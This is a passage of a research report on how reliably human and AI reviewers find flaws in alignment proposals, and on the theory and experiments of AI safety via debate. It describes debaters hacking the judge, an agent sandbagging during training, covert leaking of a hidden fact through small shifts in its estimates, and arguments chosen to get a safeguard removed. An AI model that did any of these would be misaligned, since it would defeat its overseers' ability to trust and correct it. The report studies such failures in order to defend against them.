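Together the two reviewers have found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws, so about 12 remain. If both had found the same 8 flaws instead of 4, the estimated total would have been 15, with one left to find.

Correlated errors make the estimate too low. When both reviewers notice the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, their findings overlap heavily, and they appear to have found most of the flaws. If a proposal has 20 easy and 20 hard flaws, and the probabilities are the same as before, each reviewer finds about 11 easy flaws and one hard one. About 6 of these are found by both reviewers, so together they find about 18 different flaws. The formula gives a total of about 24, which implies that they missed about 6, when they actually missed about 22.

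Other mistakes push the estimate up. If one reviewer reads only the mathematics and the other only the code, they will find few of the same flaws, however thorough they are. False alarms also raise the estimate, because they lengthen each reviewer's list and may not appear on the other's. The estimate also depends on someone deciding which criticisms count as the same. It is most useful as a warning, because two competent reviewers who read the same material and find almost none of the same flaws have probably missed many others. Close agreement is weaker evidence that few flaws remain.

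### AI and human reviewers on the same papers

Researchers who plant flaws in a paper know what reviewers should find, but the flaws are artificial. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) studied real reviews instead, and had specialists judge each criticism separately. They chose 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals whose original manuscripts and official reviews were public. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the same manuscripts. The models could open the supplementary files and the authors' code and search the web, but could not visit the publisher's sites. Each model could raise at most five criticisms per paper.

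Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviews. They judged whether each criticism was correct, how significant the correct ones were, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for the correct ones that were at least marginally significant. A criticism that got the top rating on all three counts was "fully positive". The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

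| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Fully positive criticisms | Fully positive ratings, out of all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% | 544 of 1,139 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% | 259 of 442 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% | 260 of 475 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% | 236 of 460 |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% | 244 of 833 |

The percentages are averages over papers. GPT-5.2 made more mistakes than the top-rated human, but its correct criticisms were more often significant. It scored higher on the combined measure, by a margin unlikely to be chance (p = 0.009). The other two models did about as well as the top-rated human. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's to be at least as good as the best human's on 49 per cent of papers.

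But 60 per cent is the share of GPT-5.2's comments that were good, not the share of flaws it found. The top-rated humans wrote longer reviews and received more than twice as many fully positive ratings as GPT-5.2 (last column of the table), so an author who wanted to know about as many problems as possible would have learned more from the best human.

The limit of five criticisms may have kept the models from finding more, but it may also have let them drop their weaker points. In a follow-up test, GPT-5.4 could raise up to fifteen. It then made 42 per cent of the good criticisms that humans had made of a paper, up from 27 per cent, and about 95 per cent of its own criticisms were still good. AI models judged the criticisms in that test, but the researchers had checked that such models agreed with the scientists about as often as the scientists agreed with one another.

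When two of the scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness in 86 per cent of cases but on its significance in only 60 per cent. The judges of the AI-Plans contest had disagreed in a similar way.

### How much the reviewers had in common

Kim, Yoon and colleagues also paired each criticism with every criticism by other reviewers of the same paper. They counted a pair as similar if both criticisms made the same objection to the same part of the paper. Because there were 65,704 pairs, they used an AI model to judge them. They first tested the model on 164 pairs that people had labelled, and they corrected the results for its known error rates. About 21 per cent of the pairs from two AI reviewers were similar, compared with 3 per cent of the pairs from two humans.

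Part of this gap comes from the length of the reviews, which averaged 8.8 criticisms for humans and 4.2 for AIs. When two reviewers each make nine points and share two of them, only 2 of the 81 possible pairs match. Shorter reviews with the same proportion of shared points have a higher percentage of matching pairs. A rough calculation suggests that if two AI reviewers agreed only as much as two humans do, about 6 per cent of their pairs would match. The observed figure is 21 per cent, more than three times that, so review length doesn't explain most of the overlap.

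The study also gives an indirect estimate of the share of flaws one reviewer detects. A second human reviewer also made 26 per cent of the first reviewer's criticisms, and an AI reviewer made 27 per cent of them. By the same reasoning as the overlap estimate, these percentages approximate detection rates. They are close to the 29 per cent that Schroter and colleagues measured with planted errors, but the resemblance may be partly luck because some of the criticisms were wrong or trivial.

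Together, the three AI reviewers made 46 per cent of a human reviewer's criticisms. If each had independently had a 27 per cent chance of making each criticism, they would have made 61 per cent. For criticisms that the scientists rated fully positive, one AI reviewer made 36 per cent and three made 59 per cent, but three independent reviewers would have made 74 per cent. Using models from three different companies helped, but less than the panel formula predicts. Some of the shortfall must come from differences in how hard the flaws were to find, which would also limit a human panel.

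About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had raised. The scientists judged 82 per cent of these to be correct, almost the same share as for the AI's other criticisms, and 48 per cent to be fully positive. The models were especially good at laborious checks, such as reading the code. One model found that a paper's main equation and its published algorithm described the central calculation differently. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed, and admitted to not usually checking the code because it takes too long.

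The researchers used the scientists' written comments to identify 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviewers that human reviewers did not share. The most common was not knowing a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not releasing enough detail to reproduce the analysis, but physicists at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, keep such material inside the collaboration and are not expected to publish it. The models also made excessive demands and overlooked parts of the papers. Claude Opus 4.5 complained that an air-pollution study had not corrected for a known bias, although the study did so in an equation and several lines of text.

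Alignment research has fewer settled norms than particle physics, so a reviewer who doesn't know them may do less harm. Overlooking a stated assumption could be worse, because whether an alignment proposal works often depends on an assumption stated in a single sentence.

### When models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how often different models make the same mistake, using their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, the study looked only at questions that both got wrong and measured how often they had picked the same wrong answer. Overall agreement would have been misleading, because two good models agree whenever both are right.

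On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choice would have given 33 per cent. On the other, with 349 models and usually nine wrong answers per question, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. Even unrelated models would probably show some of this agreement, because question writers try to make some wrong answers tempting.

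Models' mistakes were more alike when the models came from the same company or shared an architecture. Mistakes were also more alike among more accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures. Choosing the most accurate models for a panel therefore tends to mean choosing models that make similar mistakes.

An earlier paper, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If each model independently had a 50% chance of getting a question wrong, the probability of all 37 doing so would be less than one in a hundred billion. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six others, 36 of them did. Some of these cases may be due to errors in the official answers.

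Recent work shows the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent, worse than the best single model, which scored 90.5 per cent.

Those last two percentages are relevant to how a panel's criticisms should be pooled. Voting loses the right answer whenever only a few models give it. Collecting every answer keeps it, but somebody then has to recognise it among the wrong ones. Lucky guesses also inflate the 98.4 per cent, since 15 attempts at a multiple-choice question will often include the right answer by chance. A written criticism is easier to check than a bare choice between options because the reviewer gives reasons, so a review panel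 can gain from collecting every criticism where it would not gain from a vote.

It is tempting to let another AI model do the checking. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested models as judges and found that each one overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answers. It also marked stronger models down for being right where it was wrong. An AI model that sorts a panel's criticisms could make both mistakes, and might dismiss a good criticism because it cannot see the flaw either. Choosing the same answer on a test is not quite the same as overlooking the same flaw in a proposal, but both can come from a gap in what the models have learned. (The same problem affects research that AI systems write, as a later section explains.)

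### The cost of sorting criticisms

Every reviewer raises false alarms as well as finding real flaws. Suppose a proposal has 20 flaws that are equally hard to find, and each reviewer independently finds 30 per cent of them and raises four unique false alarms. The first reviewer finds six flaws and raises four false alarms. Five reviewers together find about 17 different flaws and raise 20 false alarms. A sixth would add about one new flaw and four more false alarms. If the reviewers tend to misread the same passages, they will repeat each other's false alarms, and the number of different ones will grow more slowly.

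Someone has to read the criticisms that only one reviewer makes. Ignoring them would remove every false alarm in this example, but it would also remove many of the discoveries that justified having a panel. With five reviewers and the easy and hard flaws described earlier, 87 per cent of the easy flaws are found by at least two reviewers, but only 2 per cent of the hard ones are.

The charity evaluator GiveWell tried using AI to criticise its own research on global health programmes. It called this red-teaming, but in this report's terms it was a critique of written work. One AI model summarised the recent academic literature on a programme. Another used the summary and GiveWell's analysis to generate 20 to 30 possible criticisms, then selected the best 15.

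About 85 per cent of the criticisms were no use, because they either were based on misunderstandings of GiveWell's work or would not have changed its conclusions. The AI could not filter its own output reliably, so GiveWell's researchers spent about 75 minutes per programme filtering it themselves. At those rates, 15 criticisms include two or three useful ones, and finding each takes roughly half an hour of a researcher's time. GiveWell later guessed that the useful share had risen to about 30 per cent, which would reduce the time per useful criticism to around 17 minutes.

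The time was well spent where GiveWell had done little research of its own. On syphilis treatment, for example, the AI found studies the researchers did not know about and raised the possibility that untreated partners would reinfect patients. It added little on insecticide-treated bed nets, which GiveWell had studied for years. GiveWell did not test whether its researchers would have learned more by reading the literature for the same 75 minutes.

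GiveWell's 85 per cent is compatible with the finding by Kim, Yoon and colleagues that more than 80 per cent of AI criticisms were correct, because GiveWell also rejected criticisms that were true but didn't affect the conclusion. The models and instructions also differed. GiveWell's standard is often more useful for an alignment proposal, because the people proposing it mainly need to know which flaws would make the plan fail.

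Finding more flaws does not always mean having more poor criticisms to sort out. Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared their own AI reviewing service with OpenAIReview. The two services raised similar shares of the good criticisms that human reviewers had made, 42 and 41 per cent. But OpenAIReview produced almost 19 criticisms per paper, about eight of which fell short on correctness, significance or evidence. The researchers' service, using GPT-5.4, produced about seven, nearly all of them good. They designed both the service and the benchmark, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

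### Two committees, one paper

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice tested how far the decision to accept a paper depends on who reviews it. In 2014, the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. Each paper had at least three reviewers from each committee, and its authors answered the two sets of reviews separately. The committees reached different decisions on 26 per cent of the papers, as Cortes and Lawrence report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

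The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 882 papers. This time the committee members did not know about the experiment. Both committees accepted 99 papers, and both rejected 462. Another 118 were withdrawn after their authors saw the first reviews. The committees disagreed about the remaining 203, or 23 per cent of the total.

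That percentage makes the process look more consistent than it was, because most submissions are rejected and two committees can easily agree to reject a weak paper. Each committee accepted about 22.7 per cent of the papers. If both had accepted papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35 per cent, of them. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 2014 experiment had given almost the same result.

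Stricter standards would not have helped. The committees picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, and only 3 papers were on both lists.

Many of the disagreements were about papers near the borderline. When the organisers showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews, the leaders said in 48 per cent of their responses that the paper could have gone either way. They stood by their own committee's decision in 45 per cent and preferred the other committee's in 7 per cent. The leaders replied about only 99 of the 203 papers, and those who replied may have been more conscientious than the rest.

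The committees agreed even less about ethics concerns. One flagged 23 papers for an ethics review and the other flagged 22, with only 3 in common. The overlap formula would give (23 × 22) / 3, or about 169 papers in need of review, four times as many as the committees found between them. But Beygelzimer and colleagues explain that reviewers were unsure what to flag. Without an agreed standard, a small overlap may mean that the committees missed many problems or that they disagreed about what counts as one, and the formula gives the same estimate in both cases.

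Because human verdicts vary so much, we learn little when an AI's verdict matches a human's. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein et al., 2026) compared GPT-5 Pro with paid expert reviewers of 60 papers in economics and social science. The model's ratings of overall quality agreed with the experts' at least as well as the experts' ratings agreed with one another, but the model was inconsistent at identifying the specific concerns the experts raised. A developer who used such a model to review an alignment proposal might get a sensible overall score without learning about an important flaw.

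The NeurIPS committees sometimes differed for the same reason, when one found an incorrect proof, a faulty method or very similar earlier work that the other missed. Four papers accepted by one committee had what the organisers considered a fatal flaw, and the conference rejected them. For two other papers, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the conference accepted both on conditions the committees worked out together.

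## How does debate work, and what is it meant to guarantee?

In a debate, the two sides answer each other in front of a judge, and in doing so largely work out which criticisms are right. The members of a panel do not answer one another, so whoever pools their criticisms has to work this out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the original rules, intended for training AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly.

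Two AI systems see the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so neither benefits from covering up the other's mistakes. In the original version, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, but many experimenters assign them opposite sides. After training, people can ask the system for its answer without running a debate.

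The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds for a given kind of question.

### From a broad claim to a checkable fact

Suppose an alignment proposal relies on a monitor, a second AI that reads an agent's code and flags sabotage. According to the proposal, the monitor catches 90 per cent of sabotage attempts it has never seen before. Alice defends this claim and Bob attacks it.

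Alice begins with a test in which the monitor flagged 900 of 1,000 sabotaged programs. Bob accepts the count, but says that 600 of the programs were also in the monitor's training data, with only the variable names changed. The monitor flagged all 600, so if Bob is right, it caught 300 of the 400 new ones, or 75 per cent. Alice and Bob now disagree only about whether those 600 programs match programs in the training data.

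Bob supplies a list of the pairs. Alice says that pair 212 does not match. The judge then compares the two ten-line programs in that pair. If they do the same thing, Alice loses. She was free to pick the most doubtful pair, so a match there is good evidence that the other 599 match too. If the programs differ, Bob loses because he overstated his case. Under the rules Irving and colleagues propose, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments.

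The judge has read twenty lines of code instead of a thousand programs and a training set. Irving and colleagues describe all the possible arguments about a question as a tree, and a debate follows a single branch of it. That branch is evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters choose their best move at every fork.

A debater may not switch to a different answer during the debate. In an example from the paper, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice can reply that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. But she loses if she switches to Hawaii, because switching concedes that Alaska was not the best answer.

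### What the judge gains in theory

Irving and colleagues made this idea precise with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a simple program, *H*, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. They asked which questions *H* can settle with different kinds of help.

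| Who helps the judge | What the judge has to establish | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | *H*(*q*) says yes | P |
| One adviser, who offers *x* | For some *x*, *H*(*q*, *x*) says yes | NP |
| Alice offers *x*, then Bob replies with *y* | For some *x*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) says yes whatever *y* Bob chooses | Σ₂P |
| Alice and Bob alternate for a polynomial number of turns | Alice has a winning move at each of her turns, whatever Bob does | PSPACE |

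With a single adviser, the judge can settle only questions whose answers are easy to check once somebody supplies them, such as how to complete a sudoku. This class of questions is called NP. PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

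Counting prime numbers shows how two debaters can narrow a dispute to a single fact that a judge can check. There are six primes from 0 to 15 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is false. Bob points to a false count, and Alice splits that half in the same way. They continue until the range contains only one number.

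| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to add small numbers and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. Sixteen numbers took four halvings, and about a billion would take thirty. If Alice had started with the true count, Bob could not have pointed to a false half.

### What the result assumes

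The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Real systems would at best come close, and Irving and colleagues could not show that nearly perfect play is also nearly honest. Training might not converge, because two debaters could learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies when neither tells any, after which either could win by lying again. The debaters must also be about equally strong, and the easiest way to arrange this is to use the same model for both. This reasoning does not cover two ordinary chatbots told to argue about a document, because they have not been trained against each other until honesty became the winning strategy.

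A human judge, unlike *H*, may refuse to give up a false belief or may misunderstand the last step. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. After enough exchanges, the judge has to check one small inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints" without knowing what these are. Irving and colleagues expected readers to find this uncomfortable and left open whether people can make such a check.

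Debate also works only for some questions. The judge must be able to inspect the disputed fact, so a debate about how a coin landed is useless if nobody will uncover the coin. The debaters can break a sum into parts, as in the primes example, but it is less clear how to do this when a conclusion depends on weighing many kinds of evidence. Debate can also fail when the process being described involves chance. Alice can choose a series of events that are each plausible but together almost impossible, and Bob will have no single false step to point to.

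### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a more serious problem, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so hard that neither side can tell which one is false, although both know that one must be. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues note that such arguments arose spontaneously in earlier experiments.

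Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is actually the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. Alice divides all the smaller numbers into intervals and asserts that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that this is false, but he has to choose an interval to challenge, and finding the right one means factoring the number. This problem did not arise in the 2018 theorem because its debaters had unlimited computing power and could factor the number.

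Suppose Alice makes a false argument with a thousand steps, one of which is wrong. If Bob challenges a step at random, he has a one in a thousand chance of finding the error, and otherwise Alice wins. The judge could reject every argument of this kind, but would then reject sound ones too, because nobody involved can tell them apart. A long alignment proposal could fail in the same way, even if everyone involved suspected an error.

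### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side can use exponentially many. The rules also work for processes that involve chance. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates one version, in which Alice claims that a procedure answers "yes" at least two-thirds of the time. The procedure is a list of instructions that may include questions to a person.

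At each step of the procedure, Alice estimates the probability that the result is 1 rather than 0, given the earlier results it depends on. A random number then decides the result. Both debaters contribute to this number, so Alice can no longer choose random outcomes that favor her. Bob may stop the debate at any step and say that Alice's estimate is wrong. The judge then repeats that step many times and compares the average with Alice's estimate. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob's objection fails. If Bob never objects, the result of the last step decides the debate.

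The judge has to examine at most one disputed step. The number of repetitions needed depends on *K*, a measure of how far small errors in the steps can change the final answer, and not on the length of the procedure. Taken literally, the formula gives millions of repetitions even when *K* is 1, so the proof shows how the number of repetitions grows but is not a guide to running a real debate.

These rules prevent obfuscation because Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps small enough to check. In software, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, including the pieces nobody doubts. The original game was attractive because the debaters could go straight to the disputed point.

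### Putting probabilities on the parts

Prover–estimator debate, described in the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, keeps the shortcut but no longer requires Bob to find the false part. He only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

1. Alice, the prover, says whether the original claim is true. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that it is, and Alice earns a small reward if a random draw from his probability matches her answer.
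2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A computer draws one combination at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out what it implies for the claim above. Alice gains if the result departs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it departs in the other direction.
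5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it. The rewards grow with each round.
6. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a 90 per cent chance of being true, but the whole claim has no chance, because it needs all ten to be true. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice has no contradiction to exploit. If she picks a subclaim and says that 90 per cent is too low, nine times in ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1. Otherwise she loses 0.9. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, which is zero.

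Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that work about this well on average, using not much more computation than Alice. He repeatedly tests his estimates against Alice's strategy and adjusts them until she can no longer tell them from the truth. The computation he needs rises steeply with the number of subclaims in each round, *q*, because the formula for it contains a factor of 8 to the power *q*. This factor is about 4,000 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten.

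### Arguments that one error would overturn

An honest Alice can also lose under these rules. If her true claim depends on a hundred subclaims, Bob can make it look improbable by calling each one slightly doubtful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee her a win only if she can split her claim in a stable way into parts she can answer.

Stability limits how much small doubts about the subclaims can add up to doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has a probability of at most δ of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most *s* × δ of being wrong, where *s* is the limit (the paper uses ρ). This must hold for every δ, no matter which errors occur together.

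Suppose the claim is that most studies find that a drug works, and 80 of 120 studies do. About 20 of those 80, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so *s* is about 4. A chain of a hundred steps that must all hold is far more fragile. If each step fails in a different 1 per cent of cases, the conclusion fails in every case, so *s* is 100. By the same reasoning, the four-claim chain in the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues has an *s* of 4.

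Alice loses if she has no stable argument, even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the rules cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They add that people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends very precisely on many uncertain judgements.

For the trained system, with *s* = 4 and subclaims five levels deep, the theorem guarantees correct answers to more than 95 per cent of questions. The guarantee requires that Alice can answer all the parts, and that her argument is stable, on all but about two or three questions in a million.

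An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which made its main theorem incorrect. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and are co-authors of the July 2026 revision.

The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen have since simplified the rules. In the version described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob either wins by showing that the argument is too sensitive to errors or picks a part to examine. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, when fewer than half do. Then at least 17 of the 66 do not support it, so checking one of the 66 at random catches her about one time in four. If she had said 50, a single miscounted paper would overturn the majority, and Bob could object to that sensitivity instead.

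Over five levels, Bob's chance of following a false claim all the way down is (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. About 3,000 debates would give him a 95 per cent chance of exposing the lie at least once. That many human judgements is a lot for one claim, but checking every branch would take 99⁵, or more than nine billion. The method works for each individual question, whereas prover–estimator debate works only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues prove that no rules can do fundamentally better if the judge is used only to answer questions and the answers are taken as given.

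### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures a different quantity, the smallest number of bits (zeros or ones) of a debate that a judge must inspect to decide it correctly. The paper shows that, for every problem that debate can efficiently decide, this number need only grow with the logarithm of the question's length. If a circuit of *s* logic gates can compute the answer (*s* here is not the stability limit), the judge needs to inspect at most log(*s*) + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million gates.

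No general method can do much better, because any question whose answer depends on all of its input requires the judge to read a number of bits that also grows logarithmically. The result covers only how much the judge reads, not how hard that material is to understand. A judge who reads so little also has few chances to notice their own mistakes.

### When a debater exploits the judge

All these theorems treat the judge's answers as correct by definition. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata challenged this in a 2026 paper on judge hacking, which means winning a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors. Their paper shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

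Splitting claims into subclaims makes the judge's errors more dangerous, because debaters can steer towards claims the judge gets wrong. Suppose a judge is right about 99 per cent of simple claims and always wrong about the remaining 1 per cent. A debate with four subclaims at each of five levels can end in 4⁵, or 1,024, different places. The judge would be wrong in about ten of them, and a dishonest debater needs to reach only one. In prover–estimator debate, Alice chooses both how to split each claim and which part to follow. Bob can protect his score by predicting the judge's mistakes, but then the training rewards both debaters for agreeing with the judge when the judge is wrong.

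A judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to safety. Voudouris and his co-authors argue, as Carro and colleagues report, that safety depends on how the judge performs on the worst claims a debater can reach. Training on debates may still be safer than rewarding a single AI for pleasing a judge. Google DeepMind found in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that this training can reduce exploitation of an AI judge on mathematics tasks.

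The main proposed remedy is a jury. Irving and colleagues had already suggested taking a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, giving more weight to better judges, and avoiding questions that people judge badly. Voudouris and colleagues recommend juries whose members differ from one another. These differences are necessary because a majority vote can amplify a shared prejudice. If seven jurors are each right 70 per cent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 87 per cent of the time. But if a common prejudice leaves each of them right only 40 per cent of the time on some question, the majority is right just 29 per cent of the time. A larger jury would do even worse, and a dishonest debater would look for such questions.

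AI jurors have this weakness too. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), using five copies of a small model instead of one raised accuracy only from 46 to 48 per cent, because the copies made the same mistakes. Voudouris and his co-authors leave open how to weigh jurors' confidence, whether jurors should confer, and whether to mix people with AI systems.

### A correct verdict with a hidden aim

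Holland and colleagues raise a problem that remains even if the judge is always right. A debater can usually win honestly in several ways, and it can choose among them for its own reasons. For example, an AI defending a good monitoring plan might have two true arguments for it. If one of them would also lead the developers to think they no longer need some other safeguard, an AI that wants that safeguard gone can use that argument and still win fairly.

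The mathematical example uses the doubly-efficient rules, which allow Alice's estimates a small tolerance. When *K* is 1, the tolerance is 1/600. Alice can shift her estimates up or down within this tolerance, depending on a hidden fact unrelated to the question, without giving Bob grounds for a successful objection. Each shift conveys very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Anyone who studied the record could learn the hidden fact, although the debate was supposed to settle only the original question.

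Holland and colleagues propose that Bob also compare Alice's estimates over a sliding window of many rounds, since a persistent bias is easier to detect than a bias in a single round. This gives the judge more work and limits only the kind of leak they studied. It would not help the judge choose between two true arguments about the monitoring plan. For someone who only wants to know whether a proposal has a flaw, judge hacking is the greater danger because it makes the verdict wrong.

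### What a safety case can take from debate

The theory of debate is mainly relevant to one of the four claims in the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, described in the first section.

| Claim in the safety case | What debate contributes | What the developer must show by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to equilibrium | A game in which honesty is meant to be the best strategy | That training has settled, and that the agent did not hold back |
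| Near equilibrium, the agent makes few mistakes | The theorems on honest play | That the judges are reliable, and that correct answers have stable arguments |
| The error rate stays low during use | A reward for continued training | That retraining keeps up as the agent's tasks change |
| The remaining errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome | Nothing | That no single decision can do much damage before retraining corrects the agent |

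The later theorems have strengthened the second claim. A developer who uses the prover–estimator rules can try to show that the agent's correct answers have stable arguments, instead of assuming that obfuscated arguments will not win. The developer should also be able to see success in Alice's average reward, which falls below a known threshold if she cannot find such arguments. But with *s* = 4 and five levels, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average of only 1/4,096, while the last round alone can change her score by as much as 1, so a developer would need a great many debates to measure the average.

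Debate helps less with the first claim. If an agent deliberately avoids some strategies during training, its opponent never learns to answer them, and the judges never see them. The debate record would look the same if the agent had not avoided any strategies, so the developer needs evidence from outside the debates that the agent was trying to win.

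## Does debate lead judges to the right answer in experiments?

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser tries to persuade the judge of one answer. In the usual version, the experimenters make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts the adviser scores 50 per cent.

The early experiments used questions about long reading passages. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of debate did not help people answer them. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read a passage that the judge could not see, and judges answered more accurately after debates between skilled humans than after consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) got the same result with AI debaters. They also found that judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants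 were.

The debaters in those experiments could quote evidence that the judge lacked, but someone judging an alignment proposal can usually read the whole proposal. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on mathematics, code and logic problems that the judge could see in full. They found smaller gains over consultancy, and no consistent gain over asking the judge for an answer directly.

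### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge also sees the whole problem. A strong AI model, the proposer, answers a question. A second copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees with the answer and why. After two rounds of rebuttals, a weaker model, the judge, rules the answer correct or incorrect. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

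The problems came from programming contests and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out the rule behind patterned grids. In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added competition mathematics.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. If 60 of 100 answers are right, a judge who approves all of them is accurate 60 per cent of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.375, the average of 0.75 on the right answers and 0 on the wrong ones.

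| Task | Proposer and critic / judge | Full debate | Answer and critic's first message | Consultancy | Answer alone | Accuracy gain, debate over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 10.8 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 10.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 7.6 |
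| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 2.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 5.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 1.5 |

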